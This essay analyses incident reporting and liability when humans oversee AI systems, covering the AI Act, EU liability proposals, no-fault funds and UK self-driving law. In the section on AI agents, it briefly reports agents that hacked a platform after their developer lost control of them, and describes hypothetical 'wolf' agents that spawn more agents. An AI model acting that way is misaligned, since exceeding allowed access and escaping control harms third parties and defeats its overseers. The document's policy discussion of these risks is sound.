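The colleague in step 4 has to be in a comparable position. A rested colleague who gets one file at nine in the morning and knows something is wrong with it will probably find the lease. The office would learn more by hiding a similar test case near the end of several colleagues' shifts. Many of them might well confirm the flag too, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment who had already answered dozens of requests.

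This step excuses the individual from punishment for a bad practice that everybody follows, but it doesn't make the practice acceptable. If nine out of ten caseworkers confirm the test case, the office has strong evidence that its oversight doesn't work, and the manager who set the quota has to answer for that.

### Whether such schemes raise reporting and reduce harm

The numbers from European aviation look good at first. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council (2020)*, the European Commission counted just over 200,000 reports in the EU's central database for 2015, when the regulation began to apply, and 291,458 for 2019, an increase of about 45%. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights.

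But the regulation also required organisations to set up reporting systems, which some had lacked, so reports might have increased even without any protection from punishment. To estimate the regulation's effect on accidents, the Commission assumed that the accident rate would otherwise have stayed flat after 2015. The rate had already been falling since 2014, so this assumption favours the regulation. The Commission says the effect is difficult to measure because reporting is only one of many closely connected safety measures, and it claims only that the regulation "likely" made a certain contribution.

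The Commission found that 11 member states had not named a body to enforce the just culture rules that protect reporters. In small organisations, colleagues could often work out who had written a report even with the name removed.

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, combined a survey of 270 US hospitals with their quality ratings and staff surveys about safety. According to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*, 211 hospitals (78%) had adopted just culture, and more than half of the hospitals reported that it had helped. Edwards found no improvement in whether staff felt their hospital punished errors, and no link between just culture and the quality ratings.

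Physician's Weekly adds that only 45% of staff said their hospital responded to errors without punishment, and that managers gave ratings about 20% higher than staff did. Self-reporting was among the three main ways of finding cases to review in only 25 of the hospitals. The study compares hospitals at a single point in time and relies on their own reports that they had adopted just culture. Many may have rewritten a policy without changing how managers behaved, so the results are better evidence that announcing a just culture achieves little than that just culture itself can't work.

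A more specific change had better results. *Improved incident reporting* tracked an emergency department that introduced a standard review of cases by colleagues, with prompt feedback and no punishment. Staff reported more incidents afterwards. Comparing trends before and after the change gives stronger evidence than a single survey, but something else that changed at the same time could also explain the increase. The study also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of not punishing people.

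*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* is a systematic review of 44 studies, none of which followed staff over time to measure, as a main outcome, how often they reported incidents or near misses after their organisation responded in a particular way. The ICE Community's article claims an improvement of up to 35% in punitive responses within a year, but this needs independent confirmation because one of the people behind the figure is an executive at Marx's company.

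Aviation also may not deserve its reputation as the model. The trade magazine 24x7 reports a comparison of 12 industries in which aviation was among the most punitive towards human error and health care among the least. Marx's company co-produced that comparison too, but it had no obvious reason to make aviation look bad.

There is reasonable evidence that fear discourages reporting and that reports can rise when an organisation changes its system, but the evidence that a just culture policy by itself reduces harm is weak. For an office considering one, the fact that it takes little money or effort to try is a better argument than the accident figures.

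### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. In December 2017 she could not find a prescribed sedative in the electronic medicine cabinet, so she overrode the cabinet, mistakenly took out a drug that paralyses the muscles and gave it to the patient, who died. Vaught reported the error promptly, as the hospital required, and the hospital dismissed her eight days later, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024). In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult.

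Vaught faced up to eight years in prison, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses make exit plans after RaDonda Vaught's conviction*, but the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. EBSCO reports that she completed it in May 2025 and that her sentence allowed the conviction to be removed from her record. State investigators had also found the hospital heavily responsible, according to NurseJournal's *RaDonda Vaught Sentenced to 3 Years Supervised Probation*, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

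The sorting procedure gives no simple answer here. Nurses told Dekeseredy and colleagues that they override medicine cabinets every day, so the override alone would probably pass the test of the comparable colleague. But prosecutors also relied on the warnings that Vaught had missed or ignored. Carol Michel, a lawyer quoted in Relias Media's *Nurse’s Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations*, thought the number of safeguards Vaught had bypassed set the case apart from ordinary mistakes. A hospital panel might have called some of this a risky habit and some of it recklessness, but its decision could not have bound the prosecutor.

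Professional bodies expected the verdict to discourage nurses from reporting errors. Begley (2022) predicted a "chilling effect" in *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, and AACN (2022), the critical-care nurses' association, warned that punishment drives problems "into the shadows". In KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict*, the nursing researcher Linda Aiken called the case an outlier but still expected fewer reports of errors and near misses.

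Dekeseredy and colleagues looked for signs of this in interviews with eight nurses at one US hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses said the case could discourage people from reporting errors, or lead them to play errors down or blame someone else. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses had kept quiet. Some no longer accepted spoken orders from doctors and waited for written ones, even if this delayed treatment. A critical-care doctor told Fortune (2022) that a sizeable share of nurses had changed how they practised to protect themselves.

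None of this measures how many errors went unreported. The eight nurses volunteered to discuss a widely reported case, and Paradiso (2022) writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses feared individual blame for system errors even before the verdict. The case is good evidence that a prosecution frightens people who have done nothing wrong. They probably report less as a result, but that has not been proven.

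### What an AI oversight scheme should collect

An office that waits for serious harm will receive few reports and learn from them too late. An overseer also sees smaller problems that nobody else can see:

| What to report | Example from the welfare office | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | She was about to confirm a flag when she noticed the lease | Which errors are easy to miss |
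| Doubtful approval | She confirmed a flag but was not sure it was right | Where the file lacks information |
| Approval that proved wrong | A claimant shows that he lives alone | Whether the cause was the data, the screen or the workload |
| Override that proved wrong | She rejected a flag, but the fraud was real | Where the software is better than its overseers |

Each report should also record how many decisions the overseer had made that day, how long she had for the one being reported, and what the screen showed. Without those details, most reports will read as admissions of fault.

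Reports of doubtful approvals may be the most useful and the easiest to collect, since pressing an "unsure" button takes a second. In the earlier example, even a careful caseworker wrongly confirms about 4 flags in 1,000. Suppose she marks 40 of her confirmations as doubtful, and these include two of the four mistakes. A colleague can re-read the 40 files in eight hours and, if the colleague misses neither mistake, find both. By re-reading 40 randomly chosen confirmations in the same time, the colleague would find 0.16 mistakes on average.

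Someone could press the button on every flag to protect herself. The office can discourage this by asking for one specific reason each time, such as a missing document, and by making clear that pressing it does not excuse her from reading the file.

The people who read the reports should have no power over those who write them, as in American aviation, so they should not set quotas, write appraisals or decide on promotions. They must include someone who understands the software and at least one working overseer, and they should remove names before passing anything on to managers or the provider. In an office with seven caseworkers, everyone will guess who wrote each report, so it would do better to share a scheme with other offices, as the EU's aviation regulation allows small organisations to do. The office also has to promise not to search the system's logs for the author, because the logs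 may show who confirmed a flag even when the report doesn't.

Staff will stop reporting problems if nothing happens in response. The European Union requires aviation organisations to tell their staff regularly what they have done about reported problems, partly because feedback encourages people to report. The office should not set a target for the number of reports, though. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, warns that report numbers cannot measure safety over time. If reports double, the software may have got worse, or caseworkers may have started to trust the scheme. ECRI says a scheme succeeds if people learn from the reports and act on them.

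### How the scheme fits the AI Act

The AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A near miss leads to none of these, so the Act does not require a report. One wrongly stopped payment may not count either, but software that flags one nationality twice as often as another could well breach the rules against discrimination.

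Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. These duties apply to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect on a use like the welfare office's before December 2027.

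The internal scheme therefore needs a quick route for serious cases. If the readers meet once a month, a report of a death could wait longer than the law allows. Someone should read every new report the day it arrives and decide whether the office must inform the provider.

Nothing in Article 26(5) or Article 73 stops an employer from disciplining a caseworker because of an incident report, whereas the aviation regulation forbids using reports to attribute blame. The Act's whistleblower protection does not normally cover someone who admits her own mistake either. An office that wants honest reports therefore has to protect reporters itself, in a written policy or a collective agreement. It should also send the provider details of the caseload and the screen along with the caseworker's decision, so that the provider cannot easily blame the incident on human error alone.

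### Victims, managers and prosecutors

People who have suffered harm can reasonably object that a confidential scheme hides who was responsible. A family that went six weeks without its benefit may want more than an assurance that the office has learned from it. Confidentiality should therefore cover the overseer's report but not the facts of the case, so that the family can still see its file, get the money back, hear why the payment stopped and sue. The family does lose the chance to see an individual punished for an honest mistake, but without the scheme it might never have learned that there was a mistake. This answer is less persuasive when the overseer was reckless, so a just culture doesn't protect reckless overseers.

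Another objection is that managers decide what counts as reckless. The manager who set a quota of 200 has an interest in finding that the caseworker ignored an obvious risk. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that professional groups disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, and that hindsight distorts judgment depending on how severe the outcome was. Part of the remedy is a panel that includes another overseer and excludes anyone who set the working conditions of the overseer under review. The EU's aviation rules go further by requiring organisations to consult staff representatives about their internal rules and by letting staff complain to an outside body, though the right to complain helps only where such a body exists.

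The objection about prosecutors is the hardest to answer, because no employer can promise what a prosecutor will do. Under the aviation regulation, safety and judicial authorities need only agree in advance on how to handle reports. Kentucky went further in March 2024 by passing a law that protects health workers from criminal liability for unintentional errors, with exceptions such as wilful or malicious conduct. Such a law matters much more to a technician or nurse, whose mistake can kill someone, than to a caseworker.

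A hospital should tell its staff that its promise not to punish people who report errors covers discipline, pay and promotion, but not police action. Some people will then want a lawyer before they write about a death, which will delay those reports. Near misses rarely interest a prosecutor because nobody was hurt, so an employer can protect people who report them most reliably.

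## Choosing a liability rule that does not stop at the operator

A hospital can promise not to discipline a nurse who reports an overdose, but the injured patient still needs compensation. Under existing law, the patient usually has to prove that someone at the hospital was careless or that the software was defective. Legislators and scholars have proposed rules under which the organisation running the system, all the firms behind it or a fund would pay, often regardless of what the nurse did wrong.

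### Why a large award barely deters an employee

Suppose a careful check of a proposed dose takes a nurse two minutes and lowers the chance of a €1 million injury by one in 100,000. The check is worth €10 to patients and, at the €0.50 per minute used in the earlier model, costs her €1. If she had to pay for the whole injury and could afford to, checking would be worth €10 to her as well. But if her savings and the wages a court could take come to €30,000, the check is worth only €0.30 to her, even if the award is raised to €10 million, because she can't lose more than she has.

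People who cannot pay for the harm they may cause have too little reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Alan Sykes had examined the employer's side in 1984. If only the employee is liable and she can't pay, accidents cost her firm nothing, and the firm does more of the risky activity than it would if it bore the full cost. A hospital in that position might put more patients through the dosing system with fewer nurses. The hospital also controls staffing, tools and caseload, so it can often prevent more accidents than the nurse can.

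Fear of ruin may make her check more than you would expect from the €0.30, but it may also lead her to reject sound doses or leave the job.

### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the Commission to propose strict liability for high-risk AI systems, under which a party pays for harm even if it did nothing wrong. The resolution, which included a draft law, passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. An injured person would have had to prove that the system had caused them harm. The operator could not have defended itself by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Its main defences would have been force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, and the injured person's own fault.

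The draft defines two kinds of operator, and neither term means the person at the controls. A frontend operator has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's operation. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. The hospital would be the frontend operator, and a software company that keeps updating the system could be the backend operator unless product liability law already covered it. The patient could claim the full amount from either, and they would then divide it according to how much control each had.

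A user who is not an operator would not be strictly liable. The draft's recitals mention only gross negligence or intent as grounds for a claim against such a user, which suggests that a nurse would not be liable for an ordinary mistake. But the draft does not expressly abolish national claims against her, or state whether earning a salary counts as benefiting from the system. A freelance recruiter who runs her own CV-ranking tool controls and profits from it, so she would be an operator.

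The draft would have applied strict liability only to listed high-risk systems. It defined high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random", and a recital contrasted people in a public square with patients who have agreed to surgery. A hospital's dosing system might therefore have been left off the list, even though it could kill someone.

For unlisted systems, the law would have presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could have avoided liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all updates. Under the recitals, an operator that regularly monitored the system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer would have been presumed to have operated it carefully. An employer would therefore have had good reason to keep records of its overseers' checks, whether or not they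 found anything. An injured person who lost against the employer might then have turned to the overseer. Strict liability avoids this because the operator has to pay even if it has records of its monitoring.

The draft required insurance and capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that leads to economic loss. Each cap applied to the total paid to everyone harmed by the same operation of the system. If one malfunction injured four patients and each suffered €1 million of harm, they would get €500,000 each.

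### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive instead of adopting strict liability for operators. The directive would have kept national rules on fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove. As the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and applied a rebuttable "presumption of causality". If a patient proved that a hospital had carelessly given the dosing system outdated body weights, a court could, under certain conditions, have presumed that this led to the wrong dose unless the hospital proved otherwise.

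The proposal would have helped least where a person stood between the system and the harm. A recital excluded damage caused by a human's assessment and act when the AI had only supplied information or advice, because the harm was then traceable to the human. A hospital could have argued that the nurse's approval was such an act. Adding an overseer might therefore have deprived the patient of the presumption and left him to prove the nurse's mistake under ordinary law.

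The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and published the formal notice on 6 October. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement, and it left open whether it would present another proposal. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. In May 2025, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

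American pressure may also have contributed to the withdrawal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's regulation of AI. The timing alone doesn't show that his speech changed the decision. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, had acknowledged overlaps with the new product liability rules but still saw enough gaps to continue work on it. Digital Policy Alert reports that Parliament's legal affairs committee later rejected a proposal to sue the Commission over the withdrawal.

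The dispute returned in October 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for liability rules to recent incidents involving AI agents. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended withdrawing the directive after members of Parliament asked to revive it. Days later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a split among the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. Parliament can ask for a new law but can't formally propose one, so a revival depends on the Commission.

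### A single liable firm

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study of the alternatives commissioned by Parliament's legal affairs committee, appeared between the announcement and the formal withdrawal. Bertolini agrees with Virkkunen that the directive would have left the law fragmented, because courts would have had to fit it into different national rules on fault. But he expects withdrawing it without a replacement to leave the law fragmented too. He considers keeping the proposal unchanged even worse, since a weak directive would block a better one. He would accept a uniform fault rule for high-risk systems as a compromise, but prefers to hold a single firm strictly liable.

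Bertolini illustrates the need for this with a man who has a bionic arm and dies when he drives off the road. The man may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or someone may have maintained it badly. Even if the arm was faulty, he might have avoided the crash by reacting quickly. Bertolini argues that making several parties jointly liable doesn't solve this problem, because the man's family must first show that each of them was responsible for a risk that contributed to the crash.

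Under his rule, the law would identify the liable firm in advance. Among the firms that controlled the system and used it to provide a product or service, it would be the last to deal with the injured person. A hospital patient would claim from the hospital, and someone who treats himself with a dosing system at home would claim from its provider. The firm would have to pay, with no limit on the amount. It could buy insurance, raise its prices or try to recover money from others who contributed to the accident. A hospital that had paid for a dozen similar overdoses could combine them into one claim against the manufacturer, which no single patient could do.

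The patient would therefore not need to show whether the nurse or the software made the mistake. That question might still come up when the hospital seeks recourse. Bertolini discusses recourse between businesses, so the national limits on claims against employees would still matter. A legislator who wanted to protect overseers everywhere could forbid recourse against them except for intentional harm.

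Bertolini justifies strict liability mainly by its effect on compensation. He finds no evidence that product liability has made manufacturers invest more in safety, and thinks safety regulation and reputation do more. This somewhat weakens the economic case for making firms liable. But he also reports that injured people have rarely used the product liability rules and have won even less often. Because those rules have seldom cost manufacturers anything, their effect on manufacturers is weak evidence of what a hospital would do if it had to pay for every injury.

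### Hospitals and groups of firms

Enterprise liability makes the organisation that runs or profits from an activity pay for the resulting harm. Many American doctors work in hospitals that don't employ them, so a hospital's vicarious liability may not cover their mistakes. In 1994, Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed that hospitals should be liable for malpractice by these affiliated doctors too. Under their proposal, the patient still has to prove that someone was negligent, but the hospital pays whether a surgeon, a nurse or a manager made the mistake.

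A legislator could go further and make hospitals that use AI strictly liable, so that a patient would not have to prove negligence. He would still have to prove that the treatment harmed him, and strict liability does not make that easier. In the earlier example of a scan that a technician confirmed as "not urgent", the hospital did not cause the bleeding, so the patient would need evidence that faster treatment would have prevented the damage.

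In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck proposed common enterprise liability for driverless cars. If nobody can tell which part of the car failed, a court would treat the firms that designed, built and programmed it as one enterprise and hold them jointly liable. He borrowed the idea from American consumer protection law, where courts sometimes treat closely connected companies as one.

This helps the injured person, who doesn't have to examine the software to find out which supplier was at fault. But each firm may have to insure against the full €1 million, and Bertolini objects for this reason to making several operators liable regardless of their part in the accident. If the carmaker went bankrupt, a small company that supplied one sensor could also end up paying for the carmaker's decisions, much like an overseer in a moral crumple zone. Applying the idea to a hospital or welfare office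 would require deciding whether the deployer belongs to the enterprise. If it doesn't, nobody in the enterprise controls the caseload.

### No-fault funds

New Zealand replaced most lawsuits over personal injury with a public accident scheme in 1974. The scheme pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and generally replaces 80% of lost earnings up to a limit. In return, people can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers, although they can still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. The scheme also covers injuries caused by medical treatment. A patient who receives an overdose has to show that the treatment injured him and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of it, but not whether the nurse or the software was at fault. A claimant who loses only money when a benefit is wrongly stopped gets nothing from the scheme.

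Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark introduced patient insurance between 1975 and 1992. Assessors under these schemes still consider the quality of care. One common test is whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury, which is more generous to patients than asking whether the person who treated them was negligent. If a nurse could not have noticed a wrong dose, the outcome of the claim might depend on whether the assessor considers only her decision or also the hospital's choice of system.

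Both models separate compensation from punishment. A nurse can help a patient with his claim without accusing a colleague, and a professional body can still examine the colleague's conduct. Because the fund handles claims from many hospitals, its staff may notice that the same dosing system keeps injuring people.

However, a hospital may pay the same amount into the fund no matter how many patients it injures. The fund could charge hospitals more when they cause more claims, but a small hospital may have unusually many claims in one year by chance. If the fund adjusts its charges to even out such chance differences, it also weakens the reward for preventing accidents.

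### The British immunity for self-driving cars

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a narrower rule for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities can instead fine the company responsible for its self-driving system or withdraw its authorisation.

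The immunity concerns criminal law, and the user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the car prompts her to take over, she can again be responsible for the driving once the time allowed for the handover has passed. The Act requires the car to give her enough warning and to cope safely if she doesn't respond, which addresses the sudden handovers that Elish criticised. Under an Act of 2018, the car's insurer compensates people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

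The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe. It counts a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it and standing ready to intervene, which is what Uber employed her to do. The immunity can't simply be extended to nurses or caseworkers, because it applies only when the human has nothing to oversee. A legislator could still follow the Act in setting out in advance when the person is responsible and when the company is.

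The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but its main rules need further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. A user-in-charge can't rely on the immunity until the rules are in force and the government has authorised her car.

### Proposals for AI agents

An AI agent can divide a task among thousands of other agents, which makes it hard to find the human decision behind a mistake. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. They took the idea from medieval English law on animals, and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them:

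| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's chatbot for businesses: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands of developers have changed: the law mostly tolerates it, but could hold a malicious or extremely careless creator liable |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as software that prioritises emergency patients: closer regulation and a liable hospital or manufacturer | "Wolf", such as agents that earn money and create more agents: existing law may reach nobody |

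The hospital's dosing system would be a pit bull. The nurse who approves its doses is more like someone the owner pays to walk the dog, so the comparison supports making the hospital liable. But the categories don't settle whether the hospital should pay only when it was careless. A company could also benefit from making its control hard to prove, because its pit bull would then look like a wolf. Farrar mentions the OpenAI agents that hacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as a version of the wolf scenario, though OpenAI was easy to identify even after it had lost control of them.

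Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, instead traces the human choices behind a system. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, his paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences distinguishes five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken after release. For each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide responsibility.

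In the overdose case, this would mean examining the hospital's staffing as well as the nurse's click. That is fairer to the nurse than looking only at the click, but it requires the kind of investigation that Bertolini wants to spare the patient. Hilbert recognises this difficulty and suggests that companies could have to show they took adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs. He also points to American law on hazardous waste, under which one company may have to pay for an entire clean-up if nobody can divide the harm. The two approaches could work together if one firm paid the patient promptly and Hilbert's questions were then used to work out what it could recover from the others.

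### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who pays the injured person | What the person must prove, besides the harm | Whose behaviour it is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 resolution, listed systems | Any operator, up to the limits | That the system caused the harm | Deployers and firms that run the system in the background |
| AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault | Fault, with help on evidence and causation | Firms that expect a court to order disclosure |
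| Bertolini's single firm | The firm that provided the product or service | That the system caused the harm | That firm, and its suppliers if it seeks recourse |
| Hospital enterprise liability, basic form | The hospital | That someone involved in the care was negligent | The hospital |
| Common enterprise liability | Any firm in the group | That the group's product failed and caused the harm | Manufacturers and suppliers |
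| No-fault fund | The fund | That the injury meets the fund's conditions | Hospitals, if their contributions depend on claims |

The British Act is not in the table because its immunity does not decide who compensates the injured person.

### One €1 million injury under four rules

Suppose the dosing system proposes ten times the right amount, the nurse approves it, and the patient suffers €1 million of harm. She can pay at most €30,000, and a no-fault fund would cover 70% of his loss. Leaving aside any claim against the manufacturer or over the hospital's own negligence, the patient receives:

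| Rule | If the nurse was careless | If no nurse could have noticed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability of the overseer alone | €30,000 | €0 | The nurse |
| Vicarious liability | €1,000,000 | €0 | The hospital, with limited recourse against her |
| Strict enterprise liability | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | The hospital |
| No-fault fund | €700,000 | €700,000 | Everyone who contributes to the fund |

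Under the first rule, the nurse loses everything she has and the patient still bears 97% of the harm. Vicarious liability solves this problem when the nurse was careless, but it also gives the patient a reason to try to prove she was careless even when the cause was the screen or the caseload.

The rules also affect what the hospital does before an accident. Suppose the chance of such an injury is 4% a year. For €20,000 a year, the hospital could give nurses more time and improve the screen, which would reduce the chance to 1%. That would prevent an average of €30,000 of harm a year, so it is worth doing. Suppose also that half of the injuries, with or without the improvement, involve a careless nurse. The hospital would save:

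- nothing if only the nurse is liable;
- €15,000 under vicarious liability, because it pays for only half of the injuries;
- €30,000 under strict enterprise liability;
- €21,000 under a fund that charges the hospital for the full cost of its claims, or nothing if its contribution is fixed.

Only strict liability and the fund with fully adjusted contributions make the improvement pay for itself. If the fund passed on half the cost of claims, the improvement would save the hospital €10,500, which is less than it costs, so the hospital would not make it. Vicarious liability would give the hospital a stronger incentive than this if courts also held it responsible for understaffing its wards.

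### Whether an overseer who risks nothing will look

The main objection to moving liability away from the overseer is that if the hospital pays for everything, the nurse may have no reason to examine the dose. She can still face discipline, prosecution or the loss of her licence, but as the earlier model showed, such remote risks may not be enough to make her check.

An employer that pays for mistakes has reason to reward careful checking. Unlike a court, it can act before anyone gets hurt, by planting test cases, reducing the caseload and promoting people who find errors.

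The welfare office shows how much this depends on who actually gets paid. Suppose the law makes the office pay €10,000 for every benefit payment it wrongly stops. Careful reading prevents 14 wrong stops per 1,000 flags, which saves the office up to €140,000. It takes an extra 11 minutes per file, or 183 hours per 1,000 files, which costs about €7,300 at €40 an hour. On these figures, the office has a strong financial reason to make sure its caseworkers read carefully.

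But careful reading also leads to 10 wrong rejections, each of which lets €5,000 of fraud continue. The office bears that €50,000 under every liability rule. Careful reading therefore costs the office about €57,300 in total, which it recovers only if at least 41% of the people it harms receive their compensation. If 10% do, careful reading saves the office only €14,000 in compensation, and it would be better off if its caseworkers confirmed everything. A low figure is plausible because people who have just lost their income may not know that they can claim.

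The reply also fails when the employer can't tell who checks carefully. A hospital can find out with good test cases, but if it only waits for accidents, it will learn very little about an individual nurse.

The employer may also be unable to pay. If the law makes only the overseer's direct employer liable, a hospital could hire its overseers through an agency with €50,000 in the bank, which would be as judgment-proof as the nurse. Making the hospital liable and requiring insurance would prevent this. Even a solvent employer may respond weakly to liability if claims arrive years later, after the managers who set the caseload have left.

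### Cost and insurance

Making hospitals strictly liable only for injuries involving AI can discourage them from adopting a system that makes patients safer. Suppose that without AI, a group of hospitals causes eight €1 million injuries a year and pays €4 million because only half of the patients prove fault. AI reduces the injuries to five, but under strict liability the group pays for all of them, or €5 million. The group saves €1 million a year by not using AI, while three more patients get hurt. If it were strictly liable for comparable injuries with or without AI, it would pay €8 million without AI and €5 million with it. This is a good reason to define enterprise liability by the activity, such as giving medication, rather than by the technology. Doing so would also make care more expensive, because hospitals or their insurers would pay for losses that patients now bear.

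Insurance spreads that cost, but insurers estimate risk from past claims, and new systems have few of them. The European Parliament feared that if it left compulsory insurance entirely to the market, operators would face disproportionately high, uniform premiums and choose the cheapest policy over the best cover. It rejected a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in cover, but accepted that member states could set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as a disaster in which the damage far exceeds the limits on compensation.

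A uniform premium creates the same problem as a fixed contribution to a fund. The hospital is legally liable, but spending €20,000 on more time and a better screen saves it nothing. An insurer could offer a discount to hospitals that keep caseloads low and whose nurses catch most of the errors in test cases. The hospital would then benefit from careful checking before anyone had been injured. The insurer would need to choose the test cases itself, because the hospital would have a reason to make them easy.
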